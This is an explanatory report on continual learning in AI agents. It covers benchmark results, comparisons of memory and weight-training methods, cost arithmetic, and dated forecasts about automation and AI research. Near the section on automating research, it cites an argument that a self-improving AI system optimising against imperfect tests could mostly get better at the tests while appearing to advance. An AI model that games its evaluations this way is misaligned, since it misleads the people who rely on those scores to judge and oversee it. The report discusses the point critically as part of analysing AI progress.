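| Job | Tasks | What the agent can learn | Benefit from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How each store's sales grow | Clear by the third task |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, even silent ones | Clear, and it builds up steadily |
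| Querying a database | 40 | Table names and data formats | Mostly avoids complete failures |
| Fixing issues in a codebase | 19 | How the code is organised | Very little |
| Playing poker | 120 | The opponent's weaknesses | Very little |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 | How different studies define their variables | Very little |

All twelve systems did better with memory than without it. Averaged over the six jobs, the best achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro with its full history, achieved 6.2%. By November 2026, Snorkel AI had revised the top figure to 24.1% on its *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard. Sonnet reached that figure both with its full history in context and inside the coding tool Claude Code. So frontier agents do learn from a sequence of tasks, but they improve at most about a quarter as much as they could.

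That quarter is hard to interpret, because it may be impossible for any learner to reach the maximum score. A newcomer to the database has to run some queries before knowing where anything is. Human scores would show how much improvement is realistic, but Snorkel AI was still collecting them for some of the jobs.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems, but their results support this for ACE and not for Mem0. ACE, which keeps a written playbook, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost \$63 per run, while the same model with its full history gained 20.1% and cost \$18. Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, gained 20.2%, and it leads full history by 22.4% to 18.9% on the revised leaderboard. These figures are uncertain by several points, so they don't show which of the two is better.

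The agents' reasoning shows some of what went wrong. In the sales job, one agent forecast too high, then too low, and then went back to its first forecast instead of trying something in between. In the survival job, an agent dismissed useful data because it thought the definitions came from a different set of studies that didn't exist. Agents working on the database often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

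The codebase result bears on Amodei's main example. Sonnet took about as many steps to solve later issues as it would have without the earlier ones. This could be because he is right that a model can read the code and get to work, with little left to learn from experience. It could also be because the model missed shortcuts that a human engineer would have picked up.

The sequences are short, at 12 to 120 tasks, and none of the systems changed its weights. Asawa expects easy improvements to memory and context to continue for another year or two, but thinks lasting progress will come from learning in the weights. He would train models from scratch, starting with a stage that teaches them how to learn. His benchmark can't yet support that view, because nobody has used it to test a system that updates its weights as it learns.

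### A ladder of assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses tasks closer to office work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks across 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and the agent has to pass each level to reach the next. Later levels use earlier results. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor core. The agent lists the fixes the core lacks, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old core, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers.

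The researchers ran 17 combinations of a model and the software around it through all 120 tasks in a fixed order. The models' weights did not change, but the agents could carry notes and skill files from one task to the next. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the tasks' 600 levels. In a second run, agents that failed a level were told which category of requirement they had missed and could try once more. Opus 5 then passed 47.7% of levels and finished 28 of the 120 tasks. Across all 17 combinations, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points.

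This improvement shows that agents can make use of a second attempt, but not that they do better on the fortieth task because of the first 39. *Continual Learning Exam* has no run in which the agent starts each task without its notes, and says such a comparison would be needed to measure the value of retained knowledge. Its main results also include no human scores.

An agent that fails one level also fails every level after it, so pass rates can fall from the first level to the fifth even if the agent is learning. In its second run, Opus 5 passed the first level in 103 tasks, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. Of the tasks that reached each level, it passed 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, which is not a steady decline. These rates don't show whether it was learning either, because the tasks that get far are also the ones it was good at, and later levels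 have more requirements.

Strict grading lowers all the scores, because the agent must meet every requirement to pass a level, and a level has 27 on average. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each one would pass only $0.97^{27}$, or about 44%, of levels. The grader is a language model, and its judgments matched people's on 96.9% of individual requirements in a sample. If its errors were also independent, more than half of all gradings would contain at least one, and a single wrongly failed requirement is enough to fail a level. Errors probably cluster in a few ambiguous requirements, which would reduce the share of gradings affected.

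The software around the model also made a large difference. Six models each ran in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With a second attempt allowed, they averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory could explain the gap, but so could better handling of files and tools.

### Context, weights or both

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B the same tasks under each method and changed only how the model stored what it learned. They sorted 109 tasks from existing benchmarks into four groups, each sharing one environment: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory or a database. The model worked through each group's tasks in five different orders.

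The model makes 16 parallel attempts at each task, and only these first attempts count toward its score. It then learns from them and may practise the task again before moving on to the next. A higher score therefore has to come from what it learned on earlier tasks.

The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. The context method replays one successful attempt from each earlier task until its space is full. GRPO (reinforcement learning) and SDPO (self-distillation), both described earlier, each train a small adapter.

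| How the model adapts | Code repository | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

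Context added 20.6 points to the average, and GRPO added another 2.2. The gain from GRPO is not large relative to the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. But GRPO raised the average for all four context methods tested, and for one of them it added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 runs.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that, with past successes in context, the model spent less time looking up code and instructions it had already seen, but skipped checks it still needed. In the database group, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking but not the unnecessary lookups.

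One of the app tasks was to split a \$119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt, the model with context alone asked each roommate for \$31.25 and submitted. The model with both context and GRPO asked for the correct \$29.75 and checked the requests before submitting. On this task, the model with context alone succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts, and the model with both succeeded in all 16. The researchers caution that they haven't shown the extra checking caused the better scores.

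These results differ sharply from those of Fallah and colleagues, who found that examples in context slightly hurt performance and that SDPO worked best. The tasks may explain the difference. Fallah's model had to learn a habit, keeping to its rules under pressure, while Mirtaheri's model mostly needed facts about its surroundings, such as how an app's commands work. The clearest change GRPO made to Mirtaheri's model was also in a habit, checking its work. This would fit Mind Lab's proposal to keep facts in context and train the weights on stable behaviour, but two experiments with small models aren't enough to establish it.

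The comparison supports Amodei's view more than Patel's, because most of the benefit came without any lasting change to the weights. However, the sequences had only 21 to 44 tasks, too few to show whether a model with lasting weight changes would keep improving after one without them had levelled off. The model also gets at least 16 automatically graded attempts at each task in fresh copies of the environment, whereas an editor can't restart the week or have a host review 16 versions of every episode.

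### Different methods for different changes

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested more methods, on several ways in which a model's work can change. Their main comparison uses Qwen3-8B and eight methods:

- GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE edits a playbook.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains on correct answers. SDFT does too, but keeps the model close to its own earlier predictions.
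- GRPO trains on scored attempts, and SDPO on pairs of better and worse answers.
- Cartridges trains a small add-on at each stage. In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

The SDPO here is not the self-distillation method that Fallah and Mirtaheri used, so its results don't confirm or contradict theirs.

In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved finance accuracy by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all of it during the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

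GEPA's forgetting is less serious than forgetting in the weights because it is easier to undo. GEPA changed the model's instructions but not its weights, so a developer could save the finance instructions and reuse them for finance questions. The model lost the skill because the experiment carried forward only one set of instructions. When a model forgets because its weights changed, restoring an old copy also removes everything it has learned since.

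The second experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that stayed the same. Harrington and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last period, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO scored on average only 0.016 higher than the untrained model on the changed facts, and at most 0.062 higher, but it didn't get worse on the unchanged facts.

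SDFT, which had done best on new subjects, did badly here. Its score on unchanged facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15. In this version of the method, the teacher is the model from the previous stage, which still gives the old answers. Staying close to that teacher protects old skills when the new material is unrelated, but hinders learning when the old answer is now wrong. Even the best scores were low, so none of the eight methods would reliably keep a company's records up to date.

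In the third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in chronological order. A single report is little help in predicting this, so the model had to learn a weak pattern over several years. GRPO got worse because a lucky guess earned the same reward as a good one. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from about chance to 62%. But by the end of training, few later reports were left to test it on, and a model that simply favoured one answer could do well in a year when most shares moved that way.

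| What changes | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | SDFT | GEPA and ACE, which lost their gains at the next stage |
| Particular facts | GEPA for the new facts, GRPO for learning some without losing others | SDFT and SDPO, which damaged unchanged facts |
| A weak trend in noisy data | SDFT and Cartridges | GRPO, GEPA and ACE |

They also tested agents on tasks in which their own actions changed the situation, such as creating a label in Gmail, renaming it and then applying it to an email. A playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40.0%, but that model was trained on a stronger model's successful attempts, not on its own experience. On ten-step chains, every version's success rate was close to zero.

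All the weight-training results come from one small model with its reasoning mode off, and the researchers prepared the lessons in advance. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to store a lesson than about whether a model can find one in a week of ordinary work. Still, a model at work would face all of these changes at once, so a developer who chose a single method would probably have to accept that it handles some of them poorly.

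### Learning a game without instructions

Unlike the tests described so far, ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March 2026, directly compares models with people. It uses small video games that the player has never seen, with no explanation of the controls, rules or goal. The player has to press buttons, watch what changes and work out how to win. The levels unlock in order, and later ones require what the player learned in earlier ones, so a model can't do well with prior knowledge alone.

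The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people. Under the rule ARC Prize announced at launch, a model that completes a level in $a$ actions, when the human standard is $h$, scores

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%, one that needs ten times as many scores 1%, and one that never finishes scores zero. Thinking between actions doesn't lower the score, so it measures how much real experience the model needs rather than how much computing power. The substitution view depends on this efficient use of experience.

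The April revision of ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all the benchmark's games, while the best frontier model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16% for the model of that name. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new model. The scoring squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so if Astra finished every level with the same efficiency, it used about 1.26 times as many actions as people, since $(1/1.26)^2 \approx 0.63$. It could also have reached the same score by matching people on some levels and failing others.

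The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, software that connects every company's models to the games in the same way. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models. Newer models have come out since, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which appears on another of Snorkel AI's leaderboards, so Astra's September score on the Standard harness may no longer be the highest.

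The same model scored 37 points higher when its experience was handled better, but added memory systems brought little or no benefit in Continual Learning Bench. OpenAI may have trained Astra to work with its own context features, whereas Mem0 and ACE have to work with models that other companies built.

These scores are strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can work out unfamiliar rules within a session, from about as little experience as a person needs. Anyone who argued in March that models lacked this ability would have to explain the scores they had reached by September. Developers may have trained their models on many similar games, but supporters of the substitution view could reasonably reply that such training is part of their plan. The models are unlikely to have simply memorised the games, because ARC Prize keeps the ones it uses for verified scores semi-private.

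A high score doesn't show that the model could keep what it learned, because it doesn't need to remember one game while playing the next, and nobody checks whether it can still play the first game a month later. The games also give much clearer feedback than a host who looks bored, because a level either ends or doesn't. And a game's rules are simple enough to discover in one sitting, so success is little evidence that the model could handle Byrnes's case, a subject whose concepts take weeks to build up.

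None of these tests measures all four of the abilities that an editor combines when learning the job:

| Test | Learns from little experience | Learns without being given a score | Keeps what it learned | Keeps its older skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | Partly: 12 to 120 tasks, no human scores yet | No | Yes, within one sequence | Partly: earlier versions of the same job |
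| Continual Learning Exam | No | No | Needed for the tasks, but not measured separately | No |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Partly: few tasks, but many attempts at each | No | Yes, over 21 to 44 tasks | Not in the main test |
| Harrington and colleagues | No | No | Yes, across stages | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, compared with people | Partly: no stated goal, but levels end when solved | Only within a game | No |

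## What the dispute implies for forecasts

A model that learns quickly within a session but retains little afterwards suits some jobs much better than others, so forecasters can draw very different conclusions from the same test results. The two features of a job that matter most are whether many employers need the same tasks done and whether those tasks are easy to replay. If many employers share the tasks, a developer can train a model for them once and sell it to all of them. If the tasks are also easy to replay, the model can practise them thousands of times before deployment.

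### Four jobs

The table sorts four jobs by these features. Neither side has published such a table, so the predictions are inferences from their arguments.

| Job | Same tasks at many employers? | Cheap to replay? | Substitution view | New-mechanism view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax preparer | Yes | Mostly, in copies of the software | Training alone is enough | Training alone is enough |
| Trial lawyer | Yes | No | Skill carries over from tasks that software can check | Good drafts, but poor strategy until models can learn from a few real cases |
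| Engineer who maintains one company's software | No | Yes, in copies of the code | Reading the code replaces months at the company | Useful from the start, but no better with experience |
| Video editor for one show | No | No | A long stretch of reading replaces the first six months | Hardly better after six months than on the first day |

Patel (2025) gives even odds that by 2028 an AI will do his small company's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. Both sides expect AI to take over most tax preparation, so success there would be weak evidence for either view. They disagree most about the video editor.

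Nobody has counted how much work falls into each row, but forecasters' guesses imply very different answers. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, told Patel in 2025 that white-collar tasks would probably be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped, because companies could collect data on each one. Patel thought that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

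Most jobs also belong in more than one row. A tax preparer learns which clients forget to mention income, and a video editor spends part of the week on routine captions. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that software engineers, supposedly the first to be replaced, deal every day with problems far from anything in the training data. So a forecast that AI will do 80% of the tasks in a job can be right even if employers still need a person for the rest.

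### Spreading the cost of training

Inefficient training can make economic sense because a developer pays for it once. If training costs $F$ and customers use the skill for $N$ tasks, the training cost per task is $F/N$.

A model can be a far worse learner than a person and still cost less to train per task, if customers use it for enough tasks. In a hypothetical example, a person's training costs \$20,000 and they do 20,000 tasks before changing jobs, so training adds \$1 to the cost of each task. A developer spends \$1 billion teaching a model the same skill, 50,000 times as much, but customers use it for 2 billion tasks, so training adds only 50 cents to the cost of each one.

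Now suppose every workplace also needs its own round of learning, which costs $L$ and serves only the $n$ tasks done there:

$$\text{training cost per task} = \frac{F}{N} + \frac{L}{n}$$

A video editor does ten small tasks a day, or about 2,500 a year, and the slow first months cost the employer \$20,000, which adds \$8 per task in the first year. If the model's local learning also cost 50,000 times as much as a person's, it would add \$400,000 per task. Even if the model saved \$30 a task in wages, the employer could afford to spend at most \$95,000 on local learning in the first year, less than five times what it spends on a person.

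Supporters of the substitution view have a good answer if context and notes are enough, because reading a company's files costs very little and $L$ is close to zero. The problem arises only where the model has to be trained, and companies are trying to reduce the cost of that too. Inc. Russia reports that investors valued Trajectory, the start-up that retrains open models on customers' feedback, at \$300 million when it had 18 employees. If one platform can automate most of the retraining work, each new workplace may add only the cost of computing.

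Money can't solve the whole problem, though. A developer can buy more expert demonstrations of tax preparation, but one host can give only a limited number of comments in six months.

### Automating research first

According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI labs have another plan for jobs they can't train models for in advance, which is to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers invent a learner that needs as little data as a person. If that works, today's models only have to become good at research, and the forecast for the video editor depends mostly on when they do.

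Forethought's account starts when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Because AI systems and people have different strengths, together they might get ten times as much done as the people alone. Progress would then speed up inside the data centre and eventually produce the new learner, which the company would deploy to learn other jobs.

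Forethought argues that a learning method developed on computer tasks could also work in a courtroom, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. People now learn string theory using an ability that evolved among hunters on the savanna.

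Two of these examples, AlphaZero and transformers, are weaker than they look. Every game AlphaZero mastered had exact rules and unlimited practice, and transformers do well where data is plentiful. The new learner would have to work without these advantages. Humans learn without them, which proves that such an algorithm exists, but it doesn't show that researchers in a data centre would find it.

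Forethought suggests developing a learning method on some computer tasks, such as programming and mathematics, then testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and old government computer systems. Developers would keep revising the method until it transferred well, and would also check it on a few real-world tasks.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that automated researchers could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without real problems to try it on. He cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A system that improves itself against imperfect tests could seem to be approaching superintelligence while mostly getting better at the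 tests.

The warning is fair, but an AI company is also a workplace, with colleagues, unwritten customs and projects that last for months, so its researchers could test a new learner there on some of the difficulties a video editor faces.

Reed also argues that better sample efficiency won't help with most jobs, because the necessary data doesn't exist. People write about closing an investment round or winning an election, but they leave no step-by-step record of doing it, and customers reveal what they want only when they make a choice. However, a new employee also starts with no data about the employer and collects it by working. Forethought expects AI to do the same, so Reed and Forethought disagree more about how long AI would take to learn by working in the economy than about whether it must.

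Forethought thinks AI could quickly learn jobs from data on people doing them. If a thousand people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would collect about 300 years of experience in four months. Learning skills particular to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the person who does it. Some companies would refuse to share their data, but others might agree if the resulting model worked only for them. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the acceleration in research. Reed expects winning customers and gathering data from them to be slow and expensive.

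The research might also stall before it produces the new learner, because of the paradigm tax on techniques that nobody has written about. Forethought replies that this handicap should be about the same at every step. Suppose the first big improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. The total time, however many improvements follow, stays below

$$\frac{12}{1-0.7} = 40 \text{ months.}$$

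If the handicap makes every step 50% longer, the limit rises to 60 months, but progress still accelerates. This assumes the handicap stays constant. If it grew by 50% at each step, each improvement would take $0.7 \times 1.5 = 1.05$ times as long as the last, and progress would slow down. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. It is more worried about computing power, because some new methods show their benefits only in larger training runs, and it says a shortage of computing power could plausibly prevent the acceleration altogether.

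### How much research agents can do

In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks of a few hours, which models can increasingly handle. His evidence is the growth in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Clark reports that horizons rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. He also reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, the organisation that measures these horizons, thinks 100 hours by the end of 2026 is not unreasonable. That forecast may be impossible to check, since METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours.

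Time horizons are also weak evidence about learning from experience. A test task has to make sense to someone new to the project, whereas 12 hours of work in the middle of a research project may depend on what the researcher learned in the previous six months.

Research also takes taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats taste separately from programming, and forecasts that AI will take over all of a company's coding before it matches the best human researcher's taste.

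Forethought thinks a shortage of data could delay that later step. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job. Reed thinks progress already works this way. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds such environments. Mechanize describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model.

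Amodei gave Patel an estimate of the effect so far. His figure of 15 to 20% for the speed-up from coding models in February 2026 was up from about 5% six months earlier. He expected it to keep rising as Anthropic removed whatever still held the work up, and he mentioned Amdahl's law, which shows why those obstacles matter. If AI does a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

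$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

A 20% speed-up in research means that AI has taken over at least a sixth of the work, and more if AI still needs time to do its share. Research would go only twice as fast if AI did half the work instantly, and ten times as fast if it did 90% instantly.

If the rest of the work consists of choosing projects and interpreting strange results, and doing these well takes months of experience, then AI's inability to learn from experience in this way would hold back the effort to give it that ability. But the plan doesn't need complete automation. People could keep doing the last tenth of the work themselves and still work up to ten times as fast, so a gap in learning could delay the plan without defeating it.

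### Predictions with dates

Several predictions are specific enough to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes one that Anthropic made to the US government in March 2025, and Transformer reports another by Douglas.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
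| Douglas and Bricken, by June 2025 | An agent that does a user's taxes on request | End of 2026 |
| Douglas, by January 2026 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | An AI video editor as good as a person after six months with the host (about 50%) | One to three years |
| Patel, mid-2026 | AI that works alongside a user for a week, then stores what it learned in its weights | End of 2027 |
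| Patel, June 2026 | More demand for human software engineers than in 2026 | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Human-like learning on the job (50%) | End of 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | Human-like learning on the job in any white-collar work (50%) | 2032 |

As of early October 2026, Douglas's prediction was not on course to come true, at least if a satisfying solution means a model that turns its own work into lasting skill. The systems sold as continual learners left much of that process to customers, and the best agents in Continual Learning Bench achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. His prediction would look more accurate under a looser definition. *When Memories Get Good* predicted that notes and longer contexts would make an everyday kind of continual learning "quite useful over 2026 and 2027", and models already work better with them.

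The tax prediction still had almost three months left. Amodei told Patel in February that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from perhaps 15% to 65–70% in about fifteen months, but Patel still called progress on computer use slow that summer. Anthropic's own deadline had not passed either, though Redwood Research doubted that the company would meet it. Amodei also told Patel in February that a "country of geniuses" clearly didn't exist yet, and that everyone in Washington would know if it did.

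Amodei's forecast for the video editor falls due between February 2027 and February 2029. He is much more confident about a longer period, giving a 95 to 99% chance that all of this happens within ten years. Patel's end-of-2027 entry describes a possible scenario without giving a probability. Its milestone is also less demanding than the one in his 2032 bet, since he has always expected laboratories to release a crude version of continual learning before a human-like one.

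The bet on software engineers won't settle much of the dispute by itself. Patel expects AI to make engineers more useful and so increase demand for them, while Amodei expects demand to eventually fall by 90% but gives no date. If software became cheap enough, companies might hire more engineers even if models learned well, and a recession could reduce hiring whether or not models learned.

Forecasts about programming have instead underestimated progress. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that the software forecasts she had made on 14 January already felt "much too conservative", ten months before they were due. These few cases don't establish a pattern, but they are what one would expect if models improve fastest on tasks where practice is easy to replay.

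Most formal forecasts don't include the learning problem directly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extends METR's time horizons, then estimates how much automated research would speed up AI progress. It assumes that data will improve in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind it, moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, because he thought data might be a tighter limit and wanted to allow for mistakes in the model. He made a single adjustment for both reasons, so it's unclear how much of the change is due to data.

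Kokotajlo, who worked on the same model, is unimpressed by most claims about what present methods can't do, since so many supposed limits have already been overcome. He makes an exception for online learning and data efficiency. He wouldn't be surprised if progress so far were only a small part of what is needed to reach human level, but he also finds it plausible that the rest will take only a few years. These views date from December 2025, and the group published an update in April 2026.

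Solving online learning could also bring later milestones forward suddenly. Patel points out that copies of one model could pool what they learn, so a single AI would in effect learn every job at once. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likewise argues that if methods for updating weights scale up, general AI may arrive sooner than expected.

In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does about $3\times10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime and that training runs would soon use $10^{27}$, over 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as efficiently as the best people while using no more computation than a brain, existing hardware would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost immediately. He inferred that until models reach that point, they will either remain less efficient learners or need much more computation for each thing they learn. A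 forecaster who expects the learning problem to last until 2032 might therefore expect superintelligence very soon after it is solved.

### Workplaces and revenue

The 2025 trial in which AI tools made experienced developers slower is now mainly of historical interest, because the models and tools have changed. Amodei's newer estimate comes from a company that sells such tools. In June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed, since compilers have written nearly all machine code for decades, as Patel remarked.

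Patel also asked Amodei where all the new software was. People say they start many projects with AI tools, but in February he didn't see many features that wouldn't otherwise exist. He also asked why the laboratory with the best coding model hadn't pulled ahead, since the leading companies still changed places every few months. Amodei answered that a 5% speed-up had been too small to matter and that the advantage was only starting to build. If he is right, the lack of visible results in early 2026 is weak evidence about whether models need to learn on the job.

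The two also disagree about why companies haven't adopted AI faster. Patel thinks people use slow adoption as an excuse for what the models can't do. He argues that a new AI worker can read a company's files in minutes, and that companies already go to great trouble to hire people. Amodei replied that large companies need approval from lawyers, security staff and managers even for tools that work well. Under both explanations, AI would spread through companies more slowly than its test scores rise, so slow adoption is weak evidence for either.

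Revenue has still grown very quickly. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was earning about \$10 billion a year at the start of 2026, and Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that the figure had passed \$65 billion by the end of July. This growth strongly supports the weak form of the substitution view, since customers are paying these sums for models whose weights don't learn from their work. It doesn't show that the same models can eventually do every job.

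Patel puts the world's wages at more than \$50 trillion a year. If only a tenth of that pays for tasks that are common and easy to practise, those tasks would still be worth \$5 trillion, about 77 times Anthropic's revenue in July. At tenfold growth a year, the company could expand for almost two years before it exceeded that sum, without replacing any worker whose value lies in what they learned on the job. The real limit would be lower, because customers won't pay as much for the model as they paid in wages, but revenue could clearly grow for a long time in either case.

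*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates the leading AI companies' combined revenue. If it grows 4.1-fold a year from \$20 billion, it reaches \$100 trillion around the end of 2031. The forecasters give this some weight but point out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, and that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate general AI.

Slow growth wouldn't prove Amodei wrong either. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might come a year or two after the "country of geniuses", and he can imagine a delay of five years, though he doubts it would be that long.
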